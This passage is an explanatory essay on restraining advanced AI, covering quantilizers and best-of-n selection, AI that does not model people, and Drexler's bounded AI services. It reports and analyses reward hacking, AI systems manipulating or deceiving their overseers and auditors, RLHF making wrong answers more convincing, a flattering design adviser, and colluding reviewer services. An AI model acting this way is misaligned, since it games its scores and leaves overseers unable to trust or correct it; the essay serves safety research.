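Write γ(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Suppose each action also has a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or more and which the developers failed to include in the goal. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the base probability, so it has to scale up what it keeps by 1/q to make the total 100%. A kept action has probability γ(a)/q and a dropped one has probability zero. (An action on the borderline gets something in between.) No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before:

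Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives:

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under γ

A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that chooses from the top 1% has at most 100 times. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. So if the base distribution has a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% has at most a one in ten thousand chance.

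The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are catastrophic. The quantilizer's risk reaches the bound when every catastrophic action is in the top 1%. This worst case is plausible, since seizing resources may score very well on the written goal. A maximiser has no such protection, because it always takes the best-scoring action, even if that action is catastrophic.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm scores higher on the written goal. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, an agent gets the most utility by raising the best action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 100%, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* contrasts this with the more common idea of maximising a score minus a penalty for unusual behaviour. An agent that does that usually settles on one action, which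 might carry all of the hidden harm.

The proof assumes that hidden effects are harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without that assumption. A quantilizer still has a guarantee if there is a limit on how much better actions can be than they look. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee, because the base distribution could contain terrible harms that equally large benefits offset on average, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or maximisation has the better guarantee.

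### Experiments and recent theory

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. A car between two hills had to reach a finishing line quickly, but its score measured how far to the right it was. A hopping robot had to move forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned. In a pinball game, players could score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the higher-scoring human demonstrations from sets of 901, 3,835 and 380.

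In all three tasks the maximisers exploited the score and did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. But only one quantilizer, with q at 1% on the hopping robot, did much better than copying all the human runs. On the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. Only the pinball game met the conditions of the theorem, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover the hopping robot, where the method worked best. The networks only approximated quantilizers, and there were few demonstrations, which may explain part of the shortfall.

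Language-model developers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-n. A model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Taylor's bound therefore applies to best-of-n with q equal to 1/n, so choosing the best of 100 answers can raise the expected harm at most a hundredfold.

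The scores are imperfect, so a hard enough search finds answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, as it does in practice. It offers an algorithm for finding the best setting. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that are unusual for the model, because the scoring model is least reliable on them.

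Something similar happens in training, where developers often penalise a model for moving away from its earlier version. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats training, selection among answers, and the repeated rewriting of prompts as three places where optimisation can happen, each with its own budget. A developer who tries to make a finished AI mild by limiting only the selection among its answers does nothing about harmful habits it picked up in training.

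The strongest recent theoretical case for a limit is Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider a very capable AI that maximises an imperfect, purely outcome-based stand-in for what its designer wants. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold, which they set no higher than what an AI that knew nothing could achieve. The danger comes from competence, since a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.

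Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information the designer must give the AI to avoid catastrophe. The number of bits is at least D/p, where D grows as safe outcomes become rarer and p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most achievable single outcome. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the corresponding figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The designer then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, if p is one in a million, which is easy to supply. If p is one in 10¹⁵, the designer needs about 500 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect p to be tiny, because an outcome in their model is a whole future history. Their proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome (or one group of similar outcomes) gives no information about the others. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, so the real requirement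 may be much lower.

Marklund and colleagues offer a remedy they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer supplies, some stand-in goal, combined with some penalty for departing from a safe starting policy, does better than the starting policy alone. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right penalty, and the improvement could be very small. They describe this as constraining capabilities, but their penalty limits how far the AI's behaviour departs from a baseline, which is closer to limiting how hard it searches than to limiting its general ability.

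In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers did not expect satisficers or quantilizers to be worth using, because limiting optimisation everywhere weakens harmless planning as well as harmful planning. The paper also describes a way to limit how far ahead the AI optimises. An overseer approves steps one at a time, so the AI has less reason to set up a trick that would bring reward later. This can prevent multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, but a crude version might leave an AI unable to make long-term plans.

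### What happens to the bound in a pivotal act

The problem is much worse for a pivotal act, because it is something people could not do before. Suppose the plans that would end the acute risk period have a combined probability of 10⁻¹² under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q at 1% can make them at most 100 times as likely, so its chance of choosing one is at most one in ten billion. To have an even chance, it would need a q no larger than 2 × 10⁻¹².

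With the same one in a million chance of catastrophe as before, the bound is now 10⁻⁶ divided by 2 × 10⁻¹², or 500,000. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound gives no protection, though catastrophe isn't certain either. To have an even chance of success and at most a 1% chance of catastrophe by this argument, the developers would need a base distribution in which catastrophes had a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ or less. In general, catastrophes must be rarer than the pivotal plan, and in ordinary human behaviour they probably aren't. If people would never take an action, its base probability is zero and no quantilizer can choose it.

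Arbital makes the same objection without the numbers, saying that a quantilizer would probably fail to achieve good long-run outcomes where these are very improbable. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether realistic pivotal tasks could be quantilized. This would work only if it were enough for the AI to do better than a person by some modest factor.

#### A better base distribution

The natural reply is to replace ordinary human behaviour as the base with, for example, the designs of a team of excellent engineers or the output of an AI trained on technical work. Suppose one design in a thousand from this source were good enough. Then q could be as large as 0.2% and still give an even chance of choosing one. If catastrophes still had a base probability of one in a million, the probability of catastrophe would be at most one in 2,000, much lower than Yudkowsky expects.

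Dangerous designs probably would not stay so rare, because a source that often produces world-changing designs may well produce dangerous ones often too. Finding a plan with a probability of 10⁻¹² takes about 40 bits of selection, and a quantilizer with q at 1% supplies fewer than 7. The base distribution has to supply the other 33, so most of the ability and most of the alignment problem move there. Quantilizing is not safe by itself, because the protection comes from a base distribution in which seizing power is rare. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses for power-seeking, using a base distribution that makes every option equally likely.

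Measuring that rarity is also hard. To be 95% confident that catastrophes are no more common than one in a million, developers would need about three million independent samples with no catastrophes. They would also have to recognise a catastrophic design without building it. If the base is a capable AI that behaves well only during tests, they would learn little from the count.

#### Many small steps

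Another reply is to divide the plan into steps. A sequence of six steps, each with a base probability of one in a hundred, has a probability of 10⁻¹², but a quantilizer with q at 1% could choose the right action at each step. If the base chance of catastrophe at each step is at most one in a million, whatever happened earlier, the total risk is at most six in ten thousand.

That calculation fails if the harm comes from the combination. The factor of 100 then applies six times, which gives 10¹² and a useless bound again. MIRI reported in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming the harms are independent in the right way. Its algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so computing the answer is not much harder than ordinary optimisation.

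The assumption is the difficult part, because after five unusual steps the AI may be in a situation that no person has ever faced, and nobody can say what a person would do there or how safe it would be. A dangerous machine can also be made of harmless parts. A quantilizer might safely design one part to a human specification, but the people assembling the parts would have to judge for themselves what the whole machine could do.

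## An AI that does not model human minds

When an AI produces a design that its developers could not have produced, people have to judge whether the design is safe. Their judgement is less reliable if the AI knows what convinces them. A developer who follows the minimality principle therefore has an obvious reason to leave out knowledge of people. Researchers use the term "human model" for any representation inside an AI that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. Human models range from a rule that commuters dislike waiting to a detailed simulation of one engineer.

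### The behaviourist genie

Yudkowsky's version of this idea, described in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, is a task-directed AI that understands matter and machines very well but may model minds only in simple ways that its developers have approved. The name presumably refers to the school of psychology that studied what people do without theorising about what goes on in their heads. The restriction also covers AI minds, including to some extent the AI's own.

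Yudkowsky thought such an AI could still carry out some important kinds of pivotal act, because it could be extremely good at technology. He considered it one of fairly few open candidates for a restriction that makes an AI safer to build and still leaves it able to change the course of events. Developers would still have to solve most of the problems of building a safe genie. He listed five possible aims, which overlap:

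- **Not harming simulated people.** An AI that predicts somebody by simulating them in enough detail might create a being that can suffer. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". To rule it out, developers would need a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies a computation as definitely not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider, have no loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to be able to think.
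- **Not modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations.** The usual worry is that an AI that reasons in detail about a hostile superintelligence could come under its influence, for instance by concluding that it probably lives in a simulation the other one controls. Developers would need to detect such reasoning and stop it, or remove the AI's incentive to try it. Since nobody has seen any aliens, leaving them out should not damage the rest of the AI's picture of the world.
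- **Not manipulating the programmers.** This takes an approved class of crude human models and a reliable way to tell every time the AI tries to model a person. That includes modelling anything people partly affect, such as traffic or share prices. The AI might have a somewhat better model of what its programmers intend, but still one too poor for manipulating them.
- **Not creating beings who suffer inside the AI itself.** A subprogram that the AI writes for its own use might also be a person. The nonperson predicate would have to screen every possible subprogram and self-modification, and pass enough of them to make up a whole working AI.
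- **Making self-improvement harder to reach.** An AI that cannot model AI minds in detail has less to go on if it tries to redesign itself. Yudkowsky named no separate mechanism for this and hoped only to make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible".

The restrictions also have to last. An AI that can rewrite itself has some reason to remove a blind spot that worsens its predictions, so developers would need a blind spot that the AI would choose to keep. Nobody has built such a blind spot or a working nonperson predicate.

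Yudkowsky offered two broad designs. In one, the AI may be able to modify itself, but it detects when a question about the world is turning into a question about a mind and sends that question to the approved models. To explain why a delivery of chemicals was late, for example, it might use the supplier's average delay without reasoning about the driver.

The other design is the known-algorithm AI that does not improve itself. Its developers know what kinds of model each of its algorithms can build, so it would start out bad at modelling people, and they would have to stop it from creating better human models elsewhere. If human monitors approve each new subject the AI may think about, they can withhold approval for programmer psychology, but they have to keep up with the AI's requests. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that tries to open a new human-modelling domain once per second. If each check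 took five minutes, checking one day's requests would take 900 eight-hour shifts.

He called the restriction very severe. It would rule out several obvious ways for the AI to help with alignment or to work out what people value, even just to understand an order.

Paul Christiano doubted that the restriction would make an AI much safer. In a comment under the entry, he wrote that the idea was so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth thinking about until researchers ran out of urgent problems, partly because it would make the AI so much less useful. He also found it hard to imagine that developers could more or less control a powerful AI but lose control once it started thinking about people. He called that a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

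A commenter in a later discussion in effect replied that alignment is not all-or-nothing, and that developers who can align an AI with one set of abilities may fail with a stronger or more varied set. Which view is right depends on how the AI fails. If its goal is thoroughly wrong, an AI that doesn't understand people has one fewer way to cause a catastrophe, but it still has others, such as chemistry. The restriction helps more if people might still notice a problem before they act on the AI's work.

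### Checking the work of an AI that knows its checkers

That chance is central to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), in which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the fullest case for AI that does not model people. They observed that most practical safety research deliberately teaches AI about people. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers have the AI learn them from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant did not want to end this work, but they wanted more engineering research on AI that is not taught about people.

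Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not sure it is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities, including some outlandish ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should now trust the AI with the real city depends on what it knows. If it knows about transit but nothing about people, it has little ability to make a bad design look good. If it has a good model of human approval, it may have put some of its effort into looking good, and the developers' audit is no longer independent because it relies on the same human judgement the AI has learned to satisfy.

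Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of the AI's designs are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to the auditors. Out of 1,000 designs, 100 are good and 90 of those pass. If 5% of the 900 bad designs also look good, another 45 pass, so a design that passes has a 90/135, or 67%, chance of being good. Now suppose the auditors are just as careful and the AI produces just as many good designs, but modeling human minds raises the share of bad designs that look good from 5% to 50%. Then 450 bad designs pass, and the chance that a passing design is good falls to 90/540, or 17%.

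More generally, let g be the share of designs that are good, t the share of good designs that look good, and f the share of bad designs that look good. Then:

P(good | looks good) = gt / (gt + (1 − g)f)

A human model might raise g as well as f, because knowing when people travel and how far they will walk should help an AI design better transit. With f at 50%, g would have to rise from 10% to about 53% to bring the probability back to 67%. That might be possible for a transit system, but knowledge of people improves the design of a catalyst or a molecular machine much less, so the case for leaving out the human model is stronger there.

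An AI that models people might also learn that they hate being fooled, and avoid fooling them. Kumar and Garrabrant replied that developers would then rely heavily on the AI having learned this preference correctly, which is one of the things the audit is supposed to check.

An audit by humans can still fail when the system has no model of human minds. Developers who reject a strange design will try to fix the system and run it again. After enough rounds, they may end up with a system whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this effect to be weaker than it would be in a system that models humans, since developers debug a system far less often than the system compares options internally.

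#### Evidence from training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns by trial and error to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a small model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. After training, the model was hardly more accurate, but the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On programming tasks, where evaluators had ten minutes, this share rose by about 18 percentage points.

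These figures may be unreliable. A critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. It corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The critique did not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but how strong the effect is in practice remains unclear.

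*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the same concern to safety research that AI systems write. When people can't easily check research, training an AI on their feedback teaches it to produce work that looks correct to them, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. AI can produce such research faster than people can, and a correct solution might depend on arguments that nobody can follow. The concern is greatest where human opinion is the only test. If a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof, knowing how people think does little to help an AI pass the check.

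### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is that even developers with a correct theory of alignment may make ordinary mistakes when implementing it. Their first AGI will probably differ somewhat from the one they intended, so all designs close to the intended one should be safe too. An AI that has learned a lot about what people care about can fail in ways that depend on that knowledge, and those failures may be the worst.

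The simplest case is a plus sign that should have been a minus. If developers accidentally reverse the goal of an AI that is supposed to satisfy human preferences, it will try to bring about what people most want to avoid. Reversing an abstract goal such as solving puzzles would produce something pointless. (It might still kill everyone if it needed their resources, but it would have no reason to make them suffer.)

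OpenAI had a harmless case of this while training a version of its GPT-2 language model. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty that would normally have kept the text coherent. OpenAI had told its human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. Its developers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A model that had never learned what the raters disliked could not have failed in this way.

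A bug can also do harm by leading the AI to manipulate people. An AI that understands its operators can better predict which mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will miss, and how they will react to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". One reader thought this sounded like magical thinking, and asked whether a police data scientist should avoid predicting which crimes detectives can solve because such a program would be too close to one that plans the perfect crime.

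Garrabrant later explained that by closeness he mainly meant that people inspecting an AI from outside would struggle to tell modelling from manipulation. He also thought that an AI that models people could easily slip into manipulating them. Inspectors can see that something is wrong if an AI is thinking about people when its task is physics, but an AI that is supposed to think about its operators looks much the same whether it wants to help them or deceive them. This version of the argument is harder to dismiss, and it depends on how well people can inspect an AI's reasoning.

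The argument about threats is less convincing. If an AI cares about human welfare, somebody could try to control it by threatening to hurt people. But as a commenter pointed out, this doesn't require a bug, since others can threaten any agent that has goals. An AI that cared only about paperclips would also have no scruples about threatening people, though it would need some idea of their fears to do so effectively.

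The last two arguments overlap with Yudkowsky's aims. A detailed enough model of a person might deserve moral consideration. And because people are agents, an AI that models them well may develop parts that act like agents with goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human models increase this risk only slightly. Together, the arguments about bugs, threats and simulated minds give more reason to think human models would worsen the worst outcomes than to think they would make human extinction more likely.

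### Finding tasks that leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that somebody has to turn a vague human wish into a task that an AI can carry out without knowing anything about humans. "Design good transit" might become "minimise the average travel time between these points within this budget". The second version leaves out noise, comfort, safety and anything else the developers forgot to include. Researchers began teaching AI about human preferences largely to avoid such omissions.

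An AI can also learn about people from the task itself. From a transit system's doors, steps and timetable, it could work out roughly how big the passengers are and when they sleep. Even a collection of puzzles contains some information about the people who wrote it. One commenter warned that if developers push hard to reduce the total amount of human modelling, whatever remains may be implicit and hard to inspect. Another replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to remove every trace of humanity. This seems right, because an AI that has inferred its passengers' size would still need to know much more about people to talk its operators out of switching it off.

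The loss of usefulness is a harder problem. One objection is that each piece of information about what people want can be treated as halving the range of things the AI might do. The most useful AI is then the one that takes in and correctly interprets the most such information, which requires understanding people very well. Some tasks may also be easiest for an AI that copies parts of human thinking, and those parts contain a lot of information about human preferences.

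Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that even if developers succeed in building an AI that is superb at proving theorems or manufacturing things atom by atom, it isn't obvious how anyone would use it to make the future better. Giving a few people, or everyone, access to it does not ensure that they use it well.

### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

In 2021 Garrabrant discussed these questions with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant's position combined three claims:

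1. Developers might be able to build an AGI that only solves problems in a field such as physics.
2. This might be safer than building one that models people.
3. Such an AI might be enough to save the world.

He gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small but "non-negligible" one. He thought the combination was likely enough to deserve a lot of attention.

Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three. The larger difference was that he thought another path would probably work. His example was iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's method in which people working with AI assistants break hard problems into easier ones. Developers then train a new AI to reproduce what the whole team can do, give the team copies of the new AI, and repeat. Shah thought a plan of this kind was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as one that avoids human models.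 Garrabrant had no plan he expected to work, so he wanted people to explore several.

Shah argued that how much an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. An AI that people train on physics can stay fairly ignorant of them, but one they train to sell things has to learn about people whatever the method. On this view, developers can limit what an AI learns about people by favouring tasks such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing, without needing a special kind of AI. Shah supported doing so.

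Garrabrant's reply led them to distinguish feedback on results from feedback on reasoning. Feedback on results can contain almost no information about people, since a physics answer is right or wrong whoever checks it. But safety researchers usually also want people to judge how the AI reached its answer, because an AI judged only on its results could be reasoning in any way. Judgements about good reasoning contain a lot of information about the people who make them, and the AI will learn from it. Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, and add only 1% to that in a marketing AI.

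So a developer can't fully hide people from an AI and also have people oversee its thinking. An AI that learns to reason without human guidance may use alien methods that are hard to inspect, while one that has guidance knows more about its overseers and may be better at deceiving them. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk was greater. He guessed that with perhaps 20 years of work, people might learn to tell an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He had no hope that they could tell an AI honestly working with its overseers from one manipulating them. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, which explained most of their disagreement.

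Shah also thought the protection would weaken as the AI grew more capable. He mostly accepted that an AI that was ignorant of people and only slightly smarter than them could not trick them and seize control. But he thought a far more intelligent AI that wanted resources would have reason to study whatever stood in its way, and could learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely forever on an AI that does not model people. That fits the minimality principle well, since a minimal AI needs to stay ignorant of people only until it finishes its task.

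### How much current AI knows about people

The leading models, by contrast, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and then usually from human ratings. In measurements so far, they are very good at changing people's minds but much worse at predicting what a particular person will do.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) had AI systems and human experts argue for political positions in text conversations with members of the public. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. After about eight hours of practice against the AI with a coaching tool, the debaters were still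 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

Psychological insight may have little to do with this advantage. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. An AI could therefore overwhelm an auditor with facts about catalysts without knowing much about how people think. A word limit would help, and it is far easier to impose than ignorance of human minds. However, an AI as persuasive as a world-class debater could still mislead somebody checking its work.

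Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found AI more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. In their experiment on immigration, conversations with four chatbots raised support for a policy by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. This comparison is weaker evidence about skill than the one with the debaters, because a conversation is very different from a video. The advice to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT considerably less so, which suggests that no single technique explains the results.

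Predicting individuals is harder. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, gave models part of what a person had written or answered and asked them to predict the rest. Across 29 areas of behaviour, leading general models had a mean accuracy of 0.393 to 0.418, where 1 would be perfect. Chiron, a language model that Ye and colleagues trained further on records of human behaviour, reached 0.504. The general models were also poor at simulating social science experiments. Their estimates of the size of a treatment's effect were wrong by 1.3 to 3.9 standard deviations on average, and Chiron's by about 0.2.

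*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) tested whether models could produce research ideas in the manner of a particular scholar. They clearly made use of the scholar's earlier papers. But human judges classed at least 89% of the outputs as imitation of past work or as failed attempts to reproduce the scholar's way of thinking. (The judges agreed with one another only moderately.)

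These weaknesses are only limited reassurance, because persuasion evidently doesn't depend on predicting individuals well, and Chiron shows that developers can improve prediction with the right data. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the answers of whole groups of people, found that this ability correlates strongly (0.939) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But these models all learned from human text, so the correlation can't show whether an AI that learned to reason in some other way would also come to understand people.

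### Learning without human text

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to acquire models of humans than one trained on human text and video. This approach had already worked on a small scale, with AIs that mastered Go by playing against themselves.

Two new companies want to reach general intelligence by building systems that learn from their own experience instead of from people. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on games, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe plans for a system that discovers all knowledge through its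 own experience, with "no pre-training" and "no imitation". Silver had set out the idea in a 2025 paper with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

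Both companies object to human data because they think it limits what AI can discover, and neither has presented avoiding it as a way to keep AI ignorant of people. Both want their systems to be as general as possible. Huang and Lin hope that Ineffable's system will rediscover language. In a July 2026 lecture, Sutton said that an AI's model of the world should be able to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" (reported by Hu 2026 in *AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, "AI should evolve on its own, like a baby"). An AI that starts with no knowledge of human minds but learns from the world will soon learn about them, unless its developers keep it in a world without people.

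Such an AI would also have the problem that Garrabrant and Shah identified. It would learn to reason from rewards alone, so its thinking might be much harder to follow than that of a language model, which can write out some of its reasoning in English.

The approach is also much less developed than language models. Sutton said that nobody can yet build the design he proposes, and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. If developers of language models build AGI first, it will have been trained on a large part of what people have written about themselves.

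## Drexler's proposal to use many bounded AI services instead of one general agent

A developer who can't keep an AI ignorant of people can still restrict the jobs it does. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than the single mind others had pictured. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that performs a particular task within limits on its results, resources and time.

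A translation service, for example, may need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends with the last sentence of the text. Drexler accepted that an AI with goals of indefinite scope would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, but a system that must finish one translation quickly and with few resources gains nothing by acquiring a second data centre. This only works if the developers penalise the system for the time and resources it uses. Without that penalty, even a system with a simple goal may have no reason to stop, like the AI whose goal was to keep a button pressed.

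Drexler limited each service's task but did not want to restrict its knowledge. He wanted some services to predict human approval and disapproval in detail so that they could flag plans people would hate, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave this knowledge out.

Together, the services would eventually do everything a general AI could do, including making new services. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Agents would exist, but as products with particular uses.

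### Learning and competence

People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. Drexler thought discussions of superintelligence had confused learning ability with competence. He imagined a brilliant scientist given a drug that prevents her from forming long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, so even in people, competence doesn't strictly require further learning.

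AI developers routinely separate learning from performing a task. A learning algorithm adjusts a system during training, and the developers then release a fixed copy to do the job. Even in reinforcement learning, the finished system runs without the reward that shaped it during training.

Separating AI development from the services it produces makes testing more useful. If the released version of a service is fixed, users run the same program the developers tested, which isn't true of an AI that rewrites itself as it works. The separation also means that a translation system doesn't need to include the tools for developing AI.

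Drexler also thought it was efficient to separate learning from doing the task. If 100,000 self-driving cars send their experience to one central learner, it receives as much in an hour as a single car would gather in more than eleven years of non-stop driving. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. The developers can also test an improved version before the cars download it.

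Developers can also shape a service without understanding its inner workings, by choosing its training data, its size, what it may remember between tasks and how much computing power it may use. Drexler argued that training a system hard for one task would squeeze out other abilities, because they use resources without improving performance on that task. An efficient translation system, for example, would not be able to plan a vehicle's route. Yudkowsky holds nearly the opposite view, that a system that learns to drive red cars also learns to drive blue ones.

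### Designing a footbridge

Engineering design is the most detailed of Drexler's examples. It matters for pivotal acts too, since designing a powerful new machine is what most of them ask of the AI. Applied to something as ordinary as a footbridge, his scheme would work roughly like this:

1. One service talks to the town and finds out what it wants. Will cyclists use the bridge, and how much can the town spend?
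2. Another turns the answers into a technical specification, with a span, a load and a maximum cost.
3. A generator proposes designs, and a simulator calculates how each would bend under the load and scores it. The two repeat this many times, drawing on a library of earlier designs.
4. Rival services look for faults, such as a tendency to sway when a crowd walks in step. Another predicts what residents will object to.
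5. People choose from a short list of designs that differ in cost, benefits and risk.
6. Sensors record how the finished bridge behaves. A separate development service uses the records to improve the design tools, and testers check the new versions before anyone uses them.

None of these services is assigned to improve itself or to bring about some state of the world. Drexler pointed out that a single AGI would have to do all the same work, but nobody could see the steps.

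An AI adviser may still manipulate the people it advises, depending on how its developers score it. Suppose a sound design is worth 10 and the town has a 50% chance of accepting it. A worse design is worth 8, but a flattering presentation raises the chance of acceptance to 90%. If the adviser is scored on results, its expected score is 5 for the first design and 7.2 for the second, so it flatters. Drexler would score each design on how well it would do if the town accepted it. The sound design would then score higher, and persuasion would not affect the score. He admitted that customers may still prefer an adviser that flatters them, in which case competition would bring the manipulation back.

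The reviewing step depends on the reviewers differing from one another. If three reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults, only 0.1% get past all three when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they all miss the same ones. Drexler thought developers could easily prevent collusion by giving the services different knowledge, roles and incentives, and the same measures should make honest mistakes more independent.

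### Keeping up without a self-improving agent

A safer system cannot counter reckless rivals if it falls far behind them. Many people expected a self-improving AI to win, since each improvement would help it make the next. Drexler replied that AI research already consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires an AI that can do everything. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too, and each advance can then help produce the next without any single system rewriting its own code.

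Drexler also argued that an AI would have to be good at AI development before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. Its makers could use that skill to speed up their ordinary research before the AI became good at taking over the world. By the time anyone could build a self-improving agent, they would already have services that did most of what they wanted the agent to do.

Drexler expected competition to shift some decisions from people to AI in areas where speed is an advantage, such as missile defence and financial trading. He thought strategy was different, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and people usually have time to choose. American planners, for example, spent decades on a nuclear strategy that allows an almost immediate response.

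Drexler's proposal is quite far from a minimal aligned AGI. MIRI wanted one system with the fewest abilities that would end the acute risk period. Drexler wanted each service to be narrow, but the whole collection to cover everything, including the AI development that Yudkowsky most wanted to leave out. Under his plan, no single act would make the world safe. The collection would also make dangerous agents easier to build, and Drexler expected somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that equally capable security services could contain it by then. He also worried that people would use services badly. For example, someone might tell a system with internet access to maximise the money in an account, and it might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

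### Gwern's argument that tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, made the best-known case against relying on bounded tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* defines a tool AI as one that only provides information and leaves people to act on it, and an agent AI as one that acts on its own. Gwern argued that agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

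The economic half of the argument starts with delay. Suppose a person accounts for half the time that a trading system takes over each decision. However fast the software becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast. If a fraction h of the original time is human and the software's part becomes s times faster, the speed-up is:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When h is 0.5, making the software ten times faster speeds up the firm's work by a factor of only 1.8. Removing the person would have doubled the firm's speed before this improvement, but would now multiply it by 11. The firm therefore gains more from removing people as its AI improves.

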